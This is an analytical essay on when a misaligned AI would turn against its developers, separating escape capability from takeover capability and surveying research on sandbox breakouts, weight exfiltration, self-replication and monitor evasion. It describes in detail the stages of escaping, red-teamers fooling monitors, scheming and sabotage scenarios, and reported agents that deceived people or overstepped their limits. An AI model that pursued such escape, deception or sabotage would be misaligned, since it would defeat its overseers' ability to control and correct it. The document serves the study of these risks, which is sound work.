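# Escape capability and takeover capability: at which point would a misaligned AI turn against its developers?

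## The two thresholds and where the distinction comes from

An AI system could be capable of escaping but not of taking over. It might be able to copy itself onto rented servers, earn enough money online to pay for them and keep running there without its developer's permission. It could still have no chance of surviving a determined effort by governments to stop it, since police could seize the machines and cloud companies could close the accounts.

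Much writing about AI risk treats the ability to escape and the ability to take over as the same thing, or considers only the second. The difference affects when we should expect an AI that hides goals its developers would reject to stop cooperating. Such an AI might do so once it can escape, which may be well before it can take over, although the usual view is that it would wait until it could win outright.

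### The terms

Researchers use "misaligned" in several senses. In the sense common in discussions of catastrophe, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". That leaves open whose desires count, so a narrower definition suits this question better. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. A system pursues a goal in this sense if its behaviour steers towards some outcome across many different situations, whether or not it has feelings or an inner life.

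The definition concerns an AI's goals, not its conduct, so an AI can be misaligned for a long time without doing anything its developers would object to. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might feign good motives during training to gain power later, uses "alignment" in much the same way, for the properties of an AI's motivations that matter for safety.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An AI would escape by copying its weights to an outside server. "Escape" is an odd word for this because the developer still has the original and can retrain or delete it.

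Escape capability is the ability to get the weights out, or to run unauthorised copies, including secretly on the developer's own machines, with a fair chance of success. Takeover capability is the ability to disempower humanity as a whole despite its resistance, again with a fair chance of success. Carlsmith described such a takeover in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). One premise of its argument is that some power-seeking by AIs will grow, "in aggregate", until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Takeover capability can therefore belong to a group, since many AI systems might be able to do together what none of them could do alone.

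Nobody has defined "a fair chance" as a percentage, so neither threshold is exact, though for most purposes the vagueness does no harm. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting its weights out lacks escape capability, but it could still try to escape.

Defection is the point at which an AI stops cooperating with its developers and acts against them for its own goals. It can go unnoticed. For example, an AI that copies itself outside its developers' control and then returns to its assigned work has defected, even if no one finds the copy.

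### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known account of when a misaligned AI would defect is a story the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI systems spread into trains, cars, factories and weapons, and some cause accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement by the AIs, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude, from what looks like sound evidence, that the smarter the AI, the safer it is.

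Then a group of researchers makes progress on general machine intelligence. They test their system in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world, and it behaves more cooperatively as it becomes more intelligent. By now the people who warn of danger have a long record of false alarms. Large industries depend on further progress, and many scientists have built careers on it. The researchers let the system out, and disaster follows.

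The lesson fails because the relation between intelligence and safety reverses. Up to some level, a smarter system makes fewer mistakes and does less damage, but beyond that level, a smarter system with the wrong goals is better at achieving them. Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to reshape the world to fit its own values.

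Suppose an AI has a goal that humans would oppose if they knew of it. If it acts openly on the goal while they can still shut it down or retrain it, they will do so, and it will not achieve the goal. Cooperating avoids this and encourages people to trust the AI with more computing power and responsibility. If the AI expects to become so strong that nobody can stop it, it can wait until then and achieve its whole goal at no risk. Acting sooner would give it a head start but risk losing everything it could get by waiting.

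Bostrom places the turning point at a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His example is an AI with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, it can do this only by doing good work. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to work out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it implants them, and any attempt to stop it fails. If not, it may hide the idea until no one can resist.

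This is only one of the routes Bostrom describes, and he warns against reading the model too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival, and might expect its programmers to build another system with similar goals if they terminate it. It could then even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. In this scenario, the AI that strikes is a different system from the one that behaved harmlessly. Bostrom adds that it would be hubristic to think anyone could anticipate all the strategies open to an advanced AI.

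Later summaries dropped most of that caution. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, the online forum's wiki entry on the idea, says the AI turns on humanity once it can pursue its true objective "without risk". If the absence of risk is part of the definition, an AI that tries to escape at the first opportunity, even a poor one, has not made a treacherous turn, and readers might conclude from the definition alone that such escapes don't happen. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay in the magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas, goes further and argues that a digital system that does not age could plan over spans far longer than any human would consider.

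The argument for waiting is good if several assumptions hold. The AI has to expect to reach the later point with the same goals. Moving early has to carry a serious risk of discovery and offer the AI much less than it could get by waiting.

### Sotala's challenge

Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, questioned the argument in a 2019 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and in a 2018 summary of it, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. He objected that most discussion had settled on a single scenario, in which a research group develops a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He listed alternatives for each stage of this scenario, including the moment at which the AI turns against its developers.

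Sotala grants that Bostrom's answer is natural for an AI on its way to a decisive strategic advantage: "why act any earlier than that?" But he replies that an AI that defects on its creators may only be trying to reach a position where it can act more autonomously and hold off other, more powerful AIs, rather than trying to take over the world. That requires far less than a decisive strategic advantage. Rivalry between AIs can also make waiting risky, since another system may move first. Sotala's table of scenarios therefore gives the capability threshold for non-cooperation as "Very low to very high, depending on various factors".

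That range covers every possibility, and Sotala assigns no probabilities within it in his summary. The summary shows that other thresholds are possible besides Bostrom's, but not that AIs will defect early. Sotala also keeps Bostrom's assumption that AIs choose the moment that gives them the best chance of achieving their goals. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems of modest ability defect despite knowing that their odds are poor, because they expect worse odds if they wait. Bostrom's AI follows the same reasoning but expects waiting to improve its odds.

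In his account of the older scenario, the AI first escapes to the internet, then gathers influence and resources in secret, and then strikes. By the definition given above, it defects when it escapes, possibly long before the strike. Bostrom's argument gives the AI a reason not to reveal itself early, but much less reason to avoid an escape that it expects nobody to notice.

Sotala also points out that the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous depends on the defences it faces. For instance, the level of skill with biological weapons that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. The same holds for both thresholds here. Tighter security at a developer increases the ability an AI needs to escape, and a lapse in security can make an AI capable of escape even though the AI itself hasn't changed.

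Other authors have placed the turning point short of world domination, often without remarking on it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered a trained model that has an objective of its own and performs well on its developers' objective only to avoid modification. They called the switch to its own objective "defection" and expected it whenever the model believes that defecting will no longer cause anyone to modify it. World domination would meet that condition, and a copy on a server that the developer cannot reach might meet it too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the AI to King Lear's daughters, who professed their love while he was dividing up his kingdom, and describes it as keeping up the pretense until it has enough "capability or autonomy" to make human intervention impossible. Escape gives an AI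 autonomy, but it does not make intervention impossible if governments can still hunt the AI down.

*Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum text, makes the clearest early distinction between two levels of capability. At one level, an agent can take what it wants by force, which is close to takeover capability. At the other, it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. This overlaps with escape capability but isn't identical to it, because an AI might resist shutdown without escaping, by making itself indispensable, and an AI that escapes might still lose every copy of itself within a week.

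Carlsmith, by contrast, mostly treats "escape/take-over" as a single item. *Scheming AIs* asks whether escape/take-over will be likely enough to succeed, and whether the AI's values will get enough power afterwards. Combining the two is harmless for many of the report's purposes, since either event would reward an AI for having feigned good motives. But the difference matters a great deal for how much power the AI has afterwards, because a takeover gives it the world's resources, while an escape may leave it with a few rented servers and many people looking for it.

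### Order, incentive and behaviour

Consider a series of increasingly capable misaligned AI systems. Let *E* be the capability level at which escape becomes possible, *T* the level at which takeover becomes possible, and *D* the level at which one of these systems first defects. The usual account puts *D* at *T*, while Sotala claims that *D* could lie almost anywhere. If *E* is below *T*, the question is whether *D* falls below *E*, between *E* and *T*, or at or above *T*.

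An AI that can escape before it can take over will not necessarily defect as soon as escape is possible. A dishonest cashier can take money from the till on the first day of work, but may well hold off if he expects a promotion to the vault. Someone who says that a misaligned AI will defect as soon as it can escape is making three claims, about the order of the capabilities, the AI's incentive and its actual behaviour, and these need different kinds of evidence.

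Security tests and measurements of skill are evidence about which capability AI systems will gain first, but an AI's goals are not relevant. Escape is plausibly easier than defeating humanity, but it does not logically have to come first. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a company follows a strategic AI's advice until the company dominates the world, while the AI remains confined. Sotala also lists reasons people might release an AI voluntarily, such as competitive pressure or misplaced confidence in its values, in which case the AI would not need to escape.

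Whether escaping early would serve the AI's goals better than waiting is a separate question that depends more on argument than measurement. The answer depends on what the AI wants, how it rates its chances now and later, and what could happen to it in the meantime. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting is risky for a misaligned AI, so earlier and less capable systems could attempt a takeover.

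Neither of these shows what an actual system would do, which can only be learned by observation. A real AI may fail to notice an opportunity, misjudge its odds, or have no stable goals. Carlsmith notes that an AI playing a long game has to keep checking for openings and telling real ones from traps, and that this extra reasoning may lower its performance in training.

Arguments about escape often pass from one of these claims to another. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies have seen AIs plan to steal their own weights and have explained each incident away. It concludes that only a lack of capability now prevents an escape. The incidents are evidence about how those AIs behave, but an AI capable enough to escape may also be better at judging whether escaping would benefit it, and might decide to stay.

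*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a fictional system of roughly this kind. The misaligned model, CoCo-Q, discovers several security vulnerabilities in its data centre but does not use any of them to bid for control, because none would lead to an outcome promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It does carry out small acts of sabotage against research that might expose it or change its goals. Under the definitions used here, this sabotage is already defection, and it does not depend on CoCo-Q being able to escape.

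## What escape requires, and how far current systems get

Whether a real system in CoCo-Q's position could escape depends on what counts as an escape. People use the word both for a model that breaks out of a test and for one that keeps copies of itself running on rented servers where nobody can find them. The second gives a model far more freedom.

It helps to split escape into five stages, roughly in order of difficulty.

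| Stage | What the AI has gained | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a test environment | Access to machines or networks that its testers did not mean it to reach | Its own weights, and any way of running without its developer |
| Starting unauthorised copies inside the developer | Computing power that nobody assigned to it and nobody is watching | Independence, since the developer owns the machines and can switch them off |
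| Getting the weights out | A copy of itself that the developer cannot delete | Hardware to run the copy on |
| Paying for and running copies outside | A working copy that no longer needs the developer | Safety from anyone who goes looking for it |
| Surviving a serious effort to shut it down | Lasting independence | The power to defeat humanity |

The order can change if the developer publishes the model's weights or a person steals them for their own reasons, because the model then doesn't need to steal them itself.

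### Leaving a test environment

Developers usually test an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, inside a sandbox. The model writes a command, and a program called the harness runs it on the sandboxed machine and sends back the output so that the model can choose its next step. The model itself usually runs on separate servers with the specialised chips that large models need, and only text passes between those servers and the sandbox.

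If the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox, it can reach whatever surrounds the sandbox, such as the rest of the test machine or the open internet, and can do a lot of damage there. It does not reach the weights, which are on the other servers. It still depends on those servers for every command it gives, so the developer can end the escape by stopping the model.

An experiment at the research organisation Palisade Research shows the separation. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude and GPT models to break into a server and install a working language model on it. The models could not install themselves because their weights were at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to copy. When Qwen itself was the attacker, it ran on the same machine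 as its tools and could copy its own weights.

AI systems have already left test environments. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found and exploited real vulnerabilities and got out of a sandbox. Air and colleagues note that it did not transfer any weights or replicate itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

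### Starting unauthorised copies inside the developer

An AI company is an attractive place for a misaligned AI to stay. The company has more computing power than the AI could easily find elsewhere, and its engineers already let AI agents start jobs on its computers. An agent could start extra jobs for itself and use them to run more agents without moving the weights out of the company.

The most direct evidence on whether current agents could do this comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, assessed the systems in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared unpublished information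 about how they used and monitored AI. Most earlier assessments had covered a single model at its release, whereas this one covered whole companies, including their unreleased models.

METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

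To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in finding vulnerabilities or rewriting an existing program. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for, run other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight.

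METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, which is the motive in Bostrom's story. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a particular older AI model, found that the account had run out of credit, and searched online for a free AI service, which it used instead. An agent like this might start an unauthorised copy because it needed more computing power for its work. The findings on means and opportunity would also apply to an AI with larger ambitions, since neither depends on why the agent wants the copy.

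On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious AI, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private. According to METR, monitors that could also read his notes would have caught him almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do anything hard, so evading monitors would be much harder for them than it was for him. Rein estimated that a model doing anything substantial would give itself away within days, or weeks at most, and that Anthropic would then undo most of what it had done.

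METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

"Plausibly" is the right word because METR inferred this from tests of separate skills and from a human standing in for the AI, and did not report an agent that had done it from start to finish. The pilot's terms also favored the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no power to approve the published report. Still, a company with alarming results could have withdrawn quietly, so these terms are more likely to have made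 the findings look better than worse.

The conclusion does not cover indirect ways of undermining human control, such as CoCo-Q's sabotage. CoCo-Q carries out the sabotage within its assigned work, on machines where it has permission to run, so it is not a rogue deployment by METR's definition.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify a similar scheme in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one makes the product low. The products correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models completed a harmful objective undetected in simulations. This happened much less often with GPT-5.2 than with Gemini 3 Pro, although the two had similar capabilities. The simulations used a considerably older model,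 GPT-4.1, as the monitor, so the absolute failure rates would probably not carry over to a real company.

### Getting the weights out

Permission to run jobs on a company's machines does not include permission to download its models. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve any access to model weights, so a model that had taken over one employee's account would still have to persuade someone else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but as of May 2026 it was unclear whether the company had introduced one. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

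Copying the weights is the easy part once an AI can reach them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. The researchers had told the model that the weights were its own. The study shows that a model will sometimes issue the right commands when the files are within reach, but it barely tests whether the model could get to them.

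A model's size provides some protection against escape. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size leaves traces that a security team can look for. But AI companies routinely move files like this between machines, so the transfer might not stand out.

An AI doesn't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because anyone can download them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that Qwen was available on Hugging Face's public site and downloaded it there, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

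Air and colleagues suggest that an AI that could not get its own weights could substitute another model or use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. For a misaligned AI, this is a poor option unless the replacement shares its goals as well as its skills. For example, if Opus 4.6 ran a copy of Qwen on a stranger's server, Opus 4.6 would not have escaped in any sense that helped it.

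### Paying for and running copies outside

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a set of tests called RepliBench. It breaks self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new computers and keeping access to those computers. Each area contains several families of tasks, which a model attempts separately, so it never has to carry out the whole process at once.

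Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues' summary of the results. This standard is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed only about 7% of the time to meet it. At that rate, the chance of failing ten times in a row is roughly one half. An AI trying to steal its weights from a company might get only one attempt before somebody noticed.

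The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over about the same period, the best models went from completing fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a human an hour to more than 40%. The similar rise suggests that self-replication is mostly ordinary computer administration, which would make it hard for developers to train capable coding agents without also giving them this ability. The Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

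By the third quarter of 2025, the five best models on RepliBench were strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the tasks are simplified, so even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in practice.

Making money looks harder outside the tests. In an experiment that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs. In another, an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. These are anecdotes, but unlike benchmarks, they involve real customers and real money.

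An escaped AI might not need to earn much. Air and colleagues put hardware for the larger Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month, and a smaller version at $1 to $2 an hour. The most capable models would probably cost much more. The AI would also need someone willing to rent to it, and cloud companies often ask customers to prove their identity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave these checks as an example of a step that models could not reliably complete.

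Palisade's experiments tested whether an AI could take over a computer instead of renting one. Each run began with a single instruction to break into a server and put a working copy of a language model on it, along with the harness that lets the model act. No human helped after that. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the copy answered a question they sent it.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
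|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, in 47 and 85 runs respectively, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 12 of 36. All of these rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part, and some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in about 15% of all its runs.

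Almost all the improvement across the Claude models came in the tedious work of installation. Breaking into the server was easy for every one of them, partly because the researchers had made it easy. Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 generally transferred them and started the software, but then the copy didn't respond. Nine months after Opus 4, Opus 4.6 could do nearly the whole task.

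The copies could make further copies. The researchers set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the one in Canada. It broke into the next machine, installed itself and passed on the original instruction, and its copy did the same to the next. The chain reached the last machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

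Palisade's set-up left out much of what would make this difficult in the real world. The researchers built the target servers and gave each a single, fairly simple flaw and no defences such as intrusion detection. The login details the agent needed were stored where it could find them after breaking in, which is rare on real websites. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Outside the test, they would have to find one that was reachable, badly protected and equipped with the expensive chips a language model needs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines, which they did not test, is probably the main obstacle.

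The experiments therefore show that current models can install and run a language model on a computer they have broken into, but not that a model could keep itself supplied with computers. Even so, models have improved a lot since 2025, when most failed at the installation.

Developers have given replication less weight in their rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous, originally listed autonomous replication as a capability that would require stricter protections. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those protections, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI also moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release.

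### Surviving a serious effort to shut it down

To keep running after it escapes, an AI has to do well at the tasks METR found agents worst at. It has to know who might be watching, keep its backups running and coordinate with them, and leave records that look consistent to an investigator who compares them. Many of these tasks give no quick signal of success. An agent can rerun a program that crashes, but it may not learn that a cloud bill exposed it until its machines are shut down.

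In METR's tests, some agents trying to avoid attention drew more of it, or gave justifications that did not hold up when checked. Rein put together 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. Coming up with a good strategy from scratch is presumably harder than recognizing one.

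Older models struggled even against a simple automated process. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 model variants as services on a cluster, a set of computers managed by common software. They told each model to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down instances of it. Starting more instances in the same group helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The model had to set up a separate group that the process was not targeting.

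Most of the models detected the problem and tried to fix it, but 14 of the 21 never found the solution that worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Mistral Small 3.1 started extra instances in every run but never solved the problem. Other models launched too many instances. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched more than three in 80% of its runs, but moved its service to safety in only 20%.

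The Shanghai test is a weak guide to what a misaligned AI could do today. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might well do better. Every copy stayed inside a cluster that the model already had permission to manage, so the test didn't show whether a model could steal weights or rent a server. The models had also been told to keep a service running, so their efforts are evidence of skill but not of a wish to survive.

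Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement about persistence in general, an AI's ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. They found that researchers had demonstrated it only in certain laboratory settings, and that the gap between those demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". Most of their evidence predates the models that METR and Palisade tested, but METR's later finding agrees with theirs.

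Speed might help an AI make up for its poor judgement. In Palisade's experiments, each new copy in the chain took 30 to 60 minutes, with no defender present. The security company Mandiant put the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at 10 days. A defender who took that long to find the first copy could face many more on other machines. But the median describes ordinary intrusions, which few people are urgently looking for, so we can't infer much from it about how long copies would last once a developer or a government knew that an AI had escaped and made finding it a priority.

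### Which stages count as passed

AI systems can leave a test environment, since some have done so outside any experiment designed to see whether they could. They can probably also start a small unauthorised deployment inside an AI developer, though the evidence for this is METR's judgement rather than a known case.

Closed models have not been shown to be able to get their own weights out, because neither RepliBench nor Palisade's experiments tested a model against the real protections around its weights. Those protections differ enough between companies that a model might succeed at one company and fail at another. Open-weight models don't need this step because their weights are already public.

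Current systems partly meet the requirement of running copies outside their developer's computers. Several models can install a working copy of themselves on a computer they have broken into, at least if it is badly defended, but the evidence that an AI could keep finding or paying for computers to run on is weak. Judging by METR's finding and everything else researchers have measured, current systems could not survive a serious effort to shut them down.

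Escape capability, as defined earlier, includes secretly running unauthorised copies on the developer's own machines. The best internal systems had plausibly reached the lowest threshold for this capability by March 2026. They could have gained only a small deployment that the company would probably have found and shut down within weeks. An AI that took its weights with it and could support itself outside would have far more to gain, so knowing whether a system "can escape" is not enough to predict what a misaligned AI would do.

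These verdicts may soon be outdated. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. Developers have released stronger models since March, and Palisade's results show how quickly an obstacle can disappear. If Claude's progress at installing copies is any guide, a new model might usually get past a stage that stopped nearly every attempt by a model released nine months earlier.

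## What takeover requires, and whether it must come later

An AI that got past all five stages would be running where nobody could easily shut it down, but people would still govern the world. To take over, it would have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it and then keep them from regaining control.

Takeover would require far more computing power than survival. A few rented servers might keep an AI running, but they would not be enough for all the research and planning needed to fight every government.

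The AI would also have to withstand a coordinated response. A small escaped AI may go unnoticed, but one that is openly taking power needs defences that governments can't break, or a threat serious enough to make them hold back. Current agents are a long way from this. METR found that they could not even keep a rogue deployment running if their own developer made shutting it down a priority.

Takeover also requires maintaining physical infrastructure. Chips fail and power stations need repairs, so the AI needs robots that can do this work or enough influence over the people who do it. Those people could still turn off a power station after losing control of their government. Because takeover in Carlsmith's sense is permanent, an AI that relies on them has to keep its influence over them permanently.

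### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Bostrom's AI is so much more intelligent than people that it can invent new weapons and hack into software all over the world. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat us too, if there were enough of them and they worked together. He compares them to a highly skilled population on another planet, about as large as ours, that is trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they could not come here.

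Karnofsky asks whether AIs could take over, leaving aside whether they would want to. He imagines an AI that can do any work a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

To estimate how many, he uses figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", on how much computing power transformative AI would take. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

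10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. This might take their number into the billions.

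The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same hardware could run all 300 million at once. If it took three months, the hardware must be four times as fast, and it could run about 1.2 billion.

Two of Karnofsky's inputs each raise the number of copies tenfold. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times the compute the report expected to be available in 2036, the year he has in mind. With 10²⁹ FLOP for training and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for running each copy, the same division gives about 3 million copies, which is still more than the US armed forces but too few to rival humanity. Karnofsky points out that the report's central assumptions as a whole would give a higher number than his, because they put transformative AI later, after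 a much larger training run.

We can also start from existing hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's models were processing about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day around September 2025. Epoch AI converts this into workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's total equivalent to about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate the total is only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

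A method closer to Karnofsky's gives a much lower estimate. If each worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI could have run only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's lower figure for computing per worker, it could have run about a million.

So 300 million was at the top of the plausible range for one company in 2025, but hardware is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If OpenAI's grew at the same rate, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years. The price of a given level of performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. We can't simply multiply these trends together, because the best models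 often need more computing power than the ones they replace.

The premise of human-level ability is harder to accept. Epoch AI's 7 million workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Running more copies doesn't make up for every weakness. If a model is bad at predicting what an opponent will do, a million copies of it will tend to make the same mistake.

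### Objections to the argument

Karnofsky argues that people could not stop a takeover just by switching off the servers, because the AIs would first find somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit people through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment after the takeover, and those people could rent property and servers in their own names. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. A headquarters that grew strong enough might deter attack, as many small countries do.

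This is a good reply if AIs already run much of the economy, since switching them all off would then be very costly. It is weaker for an AI that has just escaped, which would have to build its headquarters while people searched for it.

Others expect a balance of power, in which AIs belonging to different companies and governments keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this would not help if the AIs coordinated against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. But he assumed at the outset that they would coordinate. AIs with different goals might prefer a deal with humans to a world run by a rival AI, and then each side could have hundreds of millions of AI copies.

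The calculation may even be evidence against takeover by an escaped AI. It gives the number of copies that could run on the hardware that trained the AI, which the developer still owns. If the AI escapes, the developer can run a newer model on that hardware, perhaps to help find the escaped AI.

Karnofsky also expects warning signs before a takeover, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but he doubts that a few incidents would make the world give up AI. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. In his scenario, most of the AIs behave well until they have that chance, so he shares Bostrom's assumption about when they would defect.

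### How many people an AI would still need

AIs without bodies could operate robots remotely or pay people to do physical work. Whether that would be enough for a takeover depends on what the AIs intended to do with humanity afterwards.

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone, "self-sufficient AI", in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. Its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, build power stations and repair one another. AIs would need self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, but they might not need it to take over. Cotra thinks they could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical jobs.

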